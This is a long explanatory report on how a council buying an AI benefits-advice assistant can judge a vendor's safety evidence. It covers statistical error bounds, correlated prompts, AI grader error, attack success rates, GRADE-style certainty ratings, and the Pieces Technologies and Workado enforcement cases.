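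Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that the model scored 96.3% on a prompt-injection test on which GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 99.8%, and complained that OpenAI hadn't described exactly what the test measured. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, failures rose from 2 to 37 in every 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* safety page described the new model as "on par" with the old one on disallowed content and added that the declines in most categories weren't statistically significant, so a buyer should ask about the remaining categories.

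#### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, takes a broader view. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. Answering it is one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can lose marks, much as it can with NICE.

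Each reviewer could weight the indicators differently, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only the average grades, so readers can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed. The indicators on military work and the company's position on regulation may matter to a council for other reasons, but they can't help it estimate how often residents will get wrong advice. The evidence behind the grades is more useful, particularly the evidence for a new indicator on how companies respond to serious incidents.

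*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the promises that 12 companies had made about managing catastrophic risks. On 65 weighted criteria, the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to establish later whether they kept their word. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Our council should watch for similar phrases in the vendor's answers, such as "We may notify customers of significant errors", which doesn't commit the vendor to notifying anyone.

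### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may train on them and get better scores without becoming safer. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker, and real users' conversations contain private information. Companies also want to keep valuable methods from competitors. In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic linked to a risk report it had published with parts blacked out.

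These reasons apply to only some of the items in the evidence request. A vendor can keep its test questions secret and still disclose how many tests it ran, whether it abandoned any and which version it tested. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), suggests disclosing sensitive material only to groups trusted to protect it. NICE has a similar arrangement in which companies mark confidential material, NICE removes it from the published papers, and the committee can discuss it in private. A council could sign a confidentiality agreement and let two of its benefits specialists read the prompts at the vendor's office.

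### Reporting standards

The NTIA considers standard, regular disclosure more useful for holding companies to account than letting each company choose what to reveal. Researchers have proposed several standards that could save buyers from writing their own questions.

STREAM (2025) sets out what developers should report about a safety test. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a template for describing an audit rather than the audited system, and it includes the auditors' assumptions and the limits of their work. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all the tests on one model. Reuel and colleagues' similarly named Evaluation Cards is an online service that gathers published results automatically and flags what is missing.

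| Standard | Who fills it in | Best use for the council | Main limit for the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The developer | An example of how fully to report one test | Written for a different danger |
| Audit Cards | The auditor | Judging an outside report | Needs an audit to describe |
| EvalCards | The developer | Seeing quickly which tests are missing | Describes the model, not the finished product |
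| Evaluation Cards | Mostly software | Finding out whether anyone else has reported a result | Limited to what is already public |

EvalCards are the easiest to use because the blanks are easy to see. When Dhar and colleagues completed one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, the card listed 63 languages but had no entry for safety tests or outside risk assessments. Their card for OLMo 2, another small model, gave a safety score of 80.6 without naming the measure. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with deadlines for a reply. Our council could ask for such a procedure in its tender.

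None of the four would replace the council's evidence request, because none is designed to describe the system-in-use. A form also cannot guarantee that the answers on it are true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies this weakness in rules on disclosing training data, which may require a company to publish information but provide no way to check its accuracy. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to Reuel and colleagues' service, tells readers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

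The council should therefore give most weight to answers it can check. If the vendor hands over its 2,000 prompts and the assistant's replies, the council's benefits specialists can mark a random sample and see whether the AI grader missed any serious errors.

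## Working out what the test numbers can show

If an assistant makes serious errors at a rate p, each answer has a 1 − p chance of containing none. If the answers are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, the chance that all n answers are free of serious errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and the vendor's 2,000 prompts, this is the 14% chance given earlier, which is too high for the council to rule that rate out.

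By convention, statisticians rule out a rate only if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound. To find it, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their clinical trials.

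For the vendor's test, the calculation gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Even if every other part of the test was sound, the clean result is compatible with up to 60 serious errors a month, but the vendor promises fewer than 40. The claim may still be true, but the vendor would need about 3,000 clean, independent answers to support it.

The rule applies to subgroups as well. If 200 of the prompts were about appeals, the bound for appeals would be 1.5%. The vendor tested no prompts in other languages, so there is no bound for residents who write in Polish.

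A clean test is much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the security company APIsec's research lab, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given error rate and half that rate. Kaur uses the example of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. By the same formula, a clean result on 2,000 independent prompts would multiply the odds for the second pair by about 2.7. A council that had thought those two rates equally likely would then put the chance of the lower one at 73%.

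### When a test finds errors

A vendor shouldn't have to produce a perfect score. An assistant with half the permitted error rate would get through 3,000 prompts without a serious error only 22% of the time, so requiring zero errors would reject many good products. The council can allow some errors if it uses a larger test.

For k errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is exactly 5%:

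Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. Any statistics package can solve this, and when errors are rare the result is close to a fixed number divided by n.

| Serious errors found | Upper bound | Bound for 2,000 prompts | Prompts needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.15% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.24% | 4,750 |
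| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.31% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.39% | 7,800 |

With 7,800 prompts and up to three errors allowed, the assistant with half the permitted error rate would pass 45% of the time. However, the vendor has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If it finds one error in 3,000 prompts and then extends the test to 4,750 in the hope of finding no more, an assistant that only just misses the threshold has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

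### Twenty versions of one question

The vendor made its 2,000 prompts from 100 templates, with 20 variants each, so the prompts are not independent. If the assistant has the wrong deadline for a housing benefit appeal, it will probably get several variants of that question wrong. If it has the right deadline, 20 correct answers are not much more informative than one.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their remedy is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish in 1965. For m variants per template it is:

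design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one variant produces a serious error, each of the others has about a 30% chance of producing one too. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 prompts then give as much information as about 300 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

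The council has to assume a correlation because it can't estimate one from the vendor's results. When every answer passes, the results don't vary between templates. A correlation of 0.1 would give a bound of about 0.4%, and one of 0.9 would give 2.7%.

The correlation varies widely in other tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested advice on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9, so several thousand questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Neither study measured serious errors in benefits advice, but 0.3 is not an extreme assumption.

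The design effect is also only an approximation when a test finds no errors. Under some other assumptions about how errors cluster, the same correlation gives a bound nearer 0.5%, which is still five times the rate the vendor claims. The vendor would gain more from adding templates than from adding variants of each one. With 20 variants per template and a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 1,000 templates and 20,000 error-free answers to support its claim.

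### Errors that the grader misses

The calculation so far assumes that the vendor's grader, an AI model, caught every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none. If the grader catches only 60% of serious errors, the true rate is the detected rate divided by 0.6, so a bound of 1% on detected errors becomes a bound of about 1.7% on all serious errors.

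| Assumptions about the vendor's test | Independent prompts | Upper bound | Serious errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts and a perfect grader | 2,000 | 0.15% | 60 |
| Correlation of 0.3 within templates | About 300 | About 1% | About 400 |
| The same correlation, and a grader that catches 60% of errors | About 300 | About 1.7% | Nearly 700 |

The council can't rule out the figures in the last column, but it shouldn't expect them. The true figure could be below 40, as the vendor says.

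Graders also make the opposite mistake, flagging answers that are acceptable. Rogan and Gladen published a general correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. It uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of serious errors it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable answers it passes. The answers it flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

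flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% flags 24 answers out of 2,000, or 1.2%. The corrected rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.34%, which is roughly seven serious errors. About four of the 24 flags are serious errors and the other 20 are false alarms, while about three serious errors were missed. A council that used the uncorrected 1.2% would overestimate the error rate more than threefold.

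The vendor's grader flagged none of the 2,000 answers. A grader with 99% specificity would have wrongly flagged about 20 of them even if all were acceptable, so this one must very rarely flag an acceptable answer. That could be because it is an excellent grader or because it hardly ever flags anything.

To find out, people have to mark some of the same answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments' AI institutes, recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. But when serious errors are rare, a representative sample may contain none, and the council would learn nothing about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' method lets the tester choose how many right and wrong answers to include, so benefits specialists could add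 answers they know are wrong. They would need many of these. If the grader catches 6 out of 10, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the bound for the vendor's test between 1.1% and 3.8%. If it catches 60 out of 100, the bound lies between about 1.4% and 2%. Errors that specialists invent may also be easier to spot than the assistant's own.

The correction is unreliable when the grader is poor. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Running the same grader repeatedly adds little information, since a model that misses an error once tends to miss it again. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an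 item by the same model carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Everyday errors and deliberate attacks

To estimate how often residents will get seriously wrong answers, a tester should draw prompts at random from real enquiries. Each kind of question then appears in the test about as often as it will in use, and the error rate in the sample is an estimate of the rate among the 40,000 answers a month. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is what matters to the council. Our vendor wrote its own prompts, so the bounds above strictly apply only to the kind of question the vendor would write.

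In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, the testers try to make the system fail, and they concentrate on whatever seems most likely to work. If 50 of their 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 25%. This rate measures how well the system resists people with a certain amount of skill, time and information. It doesn't mean that a quarter of residents will get bad advice. The council needs this measure too, because a fraudster might hide instructions in an uploaded letter, and a resident might keep rephrasing a question until the assistant tells her she is entitled to a payment.

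An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and about a 63% chance in 100. A vendor could therefore correctly report 1% and a critic 63% for the same system.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured the effect by giving two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first 5 times each and then 150 times each in a separate run.

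| Result | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, but the number of prompts that could produce one doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the prompts that looked safe after five tries with Qwen, 16% failed in the longer run. A buyer should therefore ask whether an attack success rate is a share of attempts or a share of prompts that failed at least once, and how many times the testers tried each prompt.

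Kaur adds that a high attack success rate doesn't necessarily make an attack method a good test. Suppose a team of testers could break into 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold, which is more than the vendor could achieve with 2,000 clean prompts in the earlier comparison. If the team could break into 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, its failure would raise the odds by only 50%. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for most real attacks. But the example gives the council a good reason to ask how the same testers fared against other products.

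### Pieces Technologies and 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, the Texas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, made a much stronger claim than our vendor's. In August 2023 it announced that it had produced more than a million summaries, covering over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 (Pieces Technologies, 2023). Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for fewer than one error per million summaries. By the time of the Texas settlement in September 2024, it had advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe one below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the one announced in 2023.

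The state doubted the figures and alleged that they might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The Texas Attorney General (2024) offered no error rate of the state's own when announcing the settlement. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it believed it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products, and pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors. The agreement carried no financial penalty. It runs for five years, although Pieces said the attorney general could rescind it on request after one.

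The rule of three shows how much evidence the claim needed. To put the upper bound at 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error. If it finds one, it needs about 474,000. Kaur calculates that if one possible error rate is half another, and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without an error can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

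Pieces had more than 5.4 million summaries by the time it settled, but checking them takes a long time. At five minutes each, clinicians would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000 summaries. Summaries of the same patient also aren't independent, and the million that Pieces announced in 2023 covered 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries per patient. If clinicians had checked one summary for each patient and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors would have been 1 in 24,000.

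Pieces's 2023 announcement also quoted a hospital executive who cited how few edits clinicians made to the summaries. But clinicians correct only the errors they notice, so a count of edits has the same weakness as an AI grader of unknown sensitivity. The advertised rate may have been right, but a hospital would have needed to know how many summaries the company had checked, and how, before relying on it.

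### Workado and the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, has since acted on an accuracy claim that was far easier to test. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, although it marketed the tool to ordinary users.

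The FTC proposed an order in April 2025 and approved the final version on 28 August, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reported. The order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC's case page records the final approval but still labels the case "Pending".

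A buyer could have exposed the gap by testing the detector on 20 texts of known origin. A detector that is right 53% of the time would get about nine wrong, whereas one that is right 98% of the time would get five or more wrong less than once in 10,000 such tests. The texts would have to be the kind the buyer planned to check, because the tool might have looked much better on academic essays.

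## Grading how well the evidence supports the claim

The vendor tested the previous version of the model, made its 2,000 prompts from only 100 templates, and let another AI model mark the answers. Each of these faults weakens the evidence in a different way, and the councillors who vote on the purchase need to know how well the evidence still supports the claim.

Health researchers make this judgement with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group began developing it in 2000 to replace a confusing variety of grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations from over 20 countries have endorsed or are using it. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and colleagues published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven articles in the BMJ.

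### How GRADE works

Assessors use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence, which is how confident they are that the true value lies on one side of a stated threshold or within a stated range. The choice of threshold can change the rating. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 6 to 52. If the smallest worthwhile benefit is 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, the whole range is above the threshold. If it is 10, part of the range falls below the threshold, and the assessors have to lower their rating of the same evidence. The council avoided this problem by fixing its threshold of 1 in 1,000 before it looked at the evidence.

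Each important outcome gets its own rating, because one study can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. Deaths are hard to miscount, for example, but a doctor who knows which drug a patient took may be biased when judging the patient's pain. The council therefore needs separate ratings for the assistant's error rate and for how it compares with the advisers.

The levels are high, moderate, low and very low. In Core GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low, because the patients who had the treatment may have differed from the others in ways that statistical adjustment can't correct for. Assessors then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

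| Reason | What it means | Example from an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Faults in a study's design or conduct may have distorted the result | The model saw the test questions in training |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Two laboratories report very different error rates for the same system |
| Indirectness | The study doesn't match the buyer's question | The vendor tested an older version |
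| Imprecision | The plausible range extends across the threshold | A clean test is too small to rule out 1 error in 1,000 |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies are missing | The vendor ran five tests and published one |

The final level determines how strongly assessors word their conclusion. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, which follows GRADE's terminology, a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably" reduces it if certainty is moderate and "may" reduce it if certainty is low. At the lowest level, its effects are "very uncertain".

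Assessors can also rate evidence up. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering one level when a sound study without randomisation finds that a treatment more than doubles or more than halves a risk, and two levels when the risk changes more than fivefold. Assessors can also rate up when an effect grows with the dose, but this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee. The council could make a similar mistake if it let residents choose between the assistant and an adviser. If most residents with simple questions chose the assistant, the assistant might make far fewer errors than the advisers without being any better at the job.

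### Where a safety test should start

Core GRADE's starting levels don't work well for most AI safety tests. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes a method for summarising comparative evidence about alternative treatments, but in a typical safety test, testers send prompts to one system and count the failures. When a study of a treatment's effects has no comparison group, assessors start the grade at low and almost always reduce it to very low. By that rule, a vendor that had specialists mark 10,000 answers to real enquiries would probably get the same grade as ours.

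Guyatt, Wang and colleagues make an exception that fits AI better. Only people who have a colonoscopy can be injured by one, so researchers can measure the risk without a comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had the procedure found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues consider these figures as free of bias as those from rigorous randomised trials. Similarly, only the assistant can produce the assistant's errors, so a good test without a comparison group could give high certainty about the first part of the council's question, whether fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain a serious error.

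The council still has to decide what a good test is. QUADAS, a tool for appraising studies of medical test accuracy, offers a way to do this. The latest version is *QUADAS-3* (2026), by Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, in which reviewers define an ideal trial for each question. According to the University of Bristol, this helps them judge both bias and whether a study applies to their question. Reviewers assess each accuracy estimate separately, because a single study can contain several.

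An AI buyer could likewise replace the randomised trial with an ideal test for each claim:

- **How often does the assistant make serious errors?** The testers draw real enquiries at random and give them to the current system-in-use. Benefits specialists mark the answers, using a definition fixed beforehand.
- **Does it make fewer than the advisers?** The assistant and the advisers answer the same enquiries, and the specialists don't know who wrote which answer. There is no need to randomise, because both can answer every enquiry.
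- **Do fewer residents lose money?** Each resident acts on the advice she gets, so here a randomised trial is still the best design. The council would assign residents to the assistant or an adviser at random and follow what happens to them.

Assessors would rate a study that matched the ideal as high, and lower the rating for important departures from it. ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing studies without randomisation, offers a precedent. Its users treat the lack of randomisation as one source of bias among several, whereas Core GRADE's users account for it by giving these studies a lower starting rating.

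The GRADE Working Group's definition of certainty covers measures of accuracy, but the group discourages "modified GRADE approaches". The council can borrow GRADE's reasoning as long as it explains its changes and doesn't call the result a GRADE rating. It would also need another method for deliberate attacks, because nobody can randomly sample attacks that people haven't invented yet.

### Looking for bias

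Bias is a systematic error, so a larger test doesn't remove it. One source of bias is contamination, which occurs when the model saw the test questions or close copies of them in training. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) says this is likely even when developers act in good faith, and gives the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had already seen the originals.

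A vendor can cause much the same problem without training a model. Our vendor might have run its 100 templates, found some serious errors, rewritten the assistant's instructions until the errors disappeared, and then reported the last run. That result would show that the assistant could answer those 100 questions, but not how well it would answer others. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some test questions for later use. The council can do this with its own enquiries, provided it never shows them to the vendor.

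An AI grader is another source of bias if nobody has checked it. OpenAI cites evidence that such graders make mistakes even in maths, sometimes marking long wrong answers as correct. Answers about benefits can also be long, and their errors may be harder to spot than errors in maths.

Testers can also introduce bias by choosing a definition or pass mark after seeing the results. A vendor that found six wrong deadlines could decide that none was "serious" because a careful resident would have checked. The council can guard against this by asking for a dated copy of the definition and the marking instructions.

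Reviewers look for such faults with signalling questions, which are short factual questions about how a study was done. PROBAST+AI is a set of these questions for models that predict health outcomes. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that the questions cover the participants and data, the predictors (the information the model uses), the outcome and the analysis. They weren't designed for AI assistants, but the council can write similar ones.

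| Part of the test | Signalling question | Answer for the vendor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Did the testers keep the prompts from everyone who trained or adjusted the system? | No information |
| System | Did they settle the instructions and filters before the test began? | No information |
| Marking | Did they define a serious error before they saw any answers? | No information |
| Marking | Did people check the AI grader's marks against their own? | Probably no |
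| Analysis | Did they choose the number of prompts and the pass mark in advance? | No information |
| Analysis | Did they report every run? | No information |

The table leaves out whether the prompts resembled real enquiries because the council will consider that under indirectness. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues warn that some checklists mix risk of bias with indirectness, so assessors may penalise a study twice for the same fault.

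*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* used PROBAST+AI and rated a whole domain at high risk of bias if the answer to any question in it was "no" or "probably no". By that rule, the vendor's marking is at high risk. But the council shouldn't treat "no information" as "no". *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST as its main tool because many of the studies it reviewed left out details that PROBAST+AI covers. A full assessment with the newer tool would have revealed mostly poor reporting "rather than demonstrated bias". The council should put the five unanswered questions to the vendor before it decides on a rating.

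Assessors should also consider which way a bias would push the result. In some malaria trials, doctors knew which patients had received an extra drug, primaquine, and so were more likely to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers didn't rate the evidence down. Similarly, if a vendor tested only the hardest enquiries and still found very few serious errors, the council would have no reason to rate the test down for that choice.

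### Whether the test matches the question

High-quality evidence can stop being relevant. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes trials from 2020 and 2021 in which antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. The World Health Organization recommended the treatments because of these trials. The omicron variant then replaced the earlier viruses, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much less active against it. Nobody had run new trials, but the guideline panel judged the old ones to be only very indirect evidence now and strongly recommended against the drugs.

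AI products themselves change, which weakens earlier evidence about them. Hill and colleagues call this "evidence decay" and argue that reviews at fixed intervals don't deal with it well, because a system may change at any time. Medical devices have a similar problem. Guidelines on glucose monitors for people with diabetes have either left out studies of obsolete models or included them but rated their evidence as less certain.

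NICE lets its assessors use evidence about an earlier version of a product, particularly when there is little about the current one. The council can therefore count the vendor's test, but should rate it down because the vendor has since changed the model that writes the answers. A smaller change, such as an extra filter, might not justify a lower rating. The vendor could strengthen its case by running both versions on the same new prompts and showing that they make similar errors.

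A buyer should be stricter than a medical reviewer about differences between the users tested and its own users. Guyatt and colleagues say that differences in patients' age or other illnesses usually don't justify rating down the evidence, because a treatment's relative effect seldom depends on them. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke may do so for both low-risk and high-risk patients. But the council wants an absolute error rate, which can vary greatly with the user and the setting. A test in English therefore gives the council little idea of the error rate for residents who write in Polish.

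A poor description of the product is also a reason to rate down the evidence. Published trials of cardiac rehabilitation described the programmes so badly that hospitals provided something quite different from what had worked. The council has the same problem if a vendor won't disclose the instructions and filters it used in a test.

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues sometimes rate evidence down two levels when it measures a surrogate outcome. They would do this if patients care about fractures but a drug was tested only on calcium and phosphate levels. They might rate the evidence down only one level if the study had measured bone density, which may predict fractures better. Similarly, if the outcome of interest is the money residents lose, evidence from a general factual benchmark such as SimpleQA would deserve to be rated down two levels. Evidence on the rate of serious errors in answers to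 real enquiries might deserve to be rated down only one.

#### Benchmarks that don't measure what they name

Vendors may also quote scores on public benchmarks whose names refer to safety, honesty or reasoning. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues examined this in benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI that powers the council's assistant. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 by keyword. An AI model screened these, and 29 experts then reviewed those that remained by hand, which left 445 papers.

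| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

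Even when a definition existed, experts might disagree with it. Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often had this problem. A council that sees a high harmlessness score should read some of the test questions before deciding what the score means.

Convenient test material can also limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that uses easy numbers because students take it without calculators. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a score on a vendor's tidy, complete questions may be a poor guide to how well the model answers residents who leave out their income or misname a benefit.

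The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. System cards often include such benchmarks, and the review's percentages may be too high or too low for them. More recently, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted two other checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. For example, two tests of honesty should rank models similarly, and neither should simply repeat the ranking from a test of something else, such as general knowledge.

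A valid benchmark may still fail to separate the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores had bunched together. A vendor's one-point lead on such a benchmark may come entirely from the wording of the prompts.

### Imprecision, inconsistency and missing tests

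The council can avoid rating down for imprecision only if the whole plausible range is below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). The range for the vendor's test extends to 0.15% even if all 2,000 prompts were independent, so the council has to rate down at least one level. Assessors using Core GRADE usually rate down two levels when the range includes both an important benefit and an important harm. The council could do something similar by choosing a second threshold, such as an error rate of 1%, above which it would never buy the assistant.

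Inconsistency matters only when there is more than one result. If a known difference between the tests explains the disagreement, such as extra safeguards in one of them, the council can rate each setting separately. It should not automatically average good and bad tests. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three trials with a low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by one day, while six trials with a high risk of bias found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the three better trials and didn't rate the evidence down for bias. By the same reasoning, ten in-house tests that found no serious errors shouldn't outweigh one sound outside test that found them in 1 answer in 200.

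Medicine also shows how much publication bias can matter. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable, and of those, 22 weren't published and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 apparently positive trials and three others.

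Assessors can rate down the evidence without first finding a missing study. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues suggest considering this when all the available studies are small and industry funded most of them. Our vendor has supplied one in-house test and no list of others, so the council has good reason to suspect that some tests are missing.

### Grading the council's claim

The council can now rate the claim that the assistant makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers.

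| Step | Reason | Change | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The test counts the assistant's own errors, so it needs no comparison group | None | High |
| Risk of bias | An AI model marked the answers, and probably nobody checked it | Down 1 | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | There is only one test | None | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The vendor used the previous version and its own prompts, all in English | Down 1 | Low |
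| Imprecision | The plausible range extends to at least 0.15% | Down 1 | Very low |
| Publication bias | The vendor hasn't listed its other tests | Down 1 | Very low |

The certainty of the evidence is very low. Three reductions are enough to lower it from high to very low, and the council has made four, so the grade doesn't depend on any one of them. It would stay the same even if the vendor produced a convincing list of its tests. In GRADE's language, it is very uncertain whether the assistant meets the threshold. This is a judgement about the evidence, and the assistant may still turn out to be excellent.

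The council can't grade the claim that the assistant makes fewer serious errors than the advisers, because the vendor tested no advisers. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues warn that guideline panels sometimes conclude that there is no evidence when they could use indirect evidence. The council could look for studies of errors by advisers elsewhere, but it would probably learn more by marking a sample of its own advisers' replies.

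### Which new study would help most

Fixing only one fault would still leave three reductions, so the grade would remain very low. The council needs a study that fixes several faults at once.

| New study | Faults it would fix | Best possible grade |
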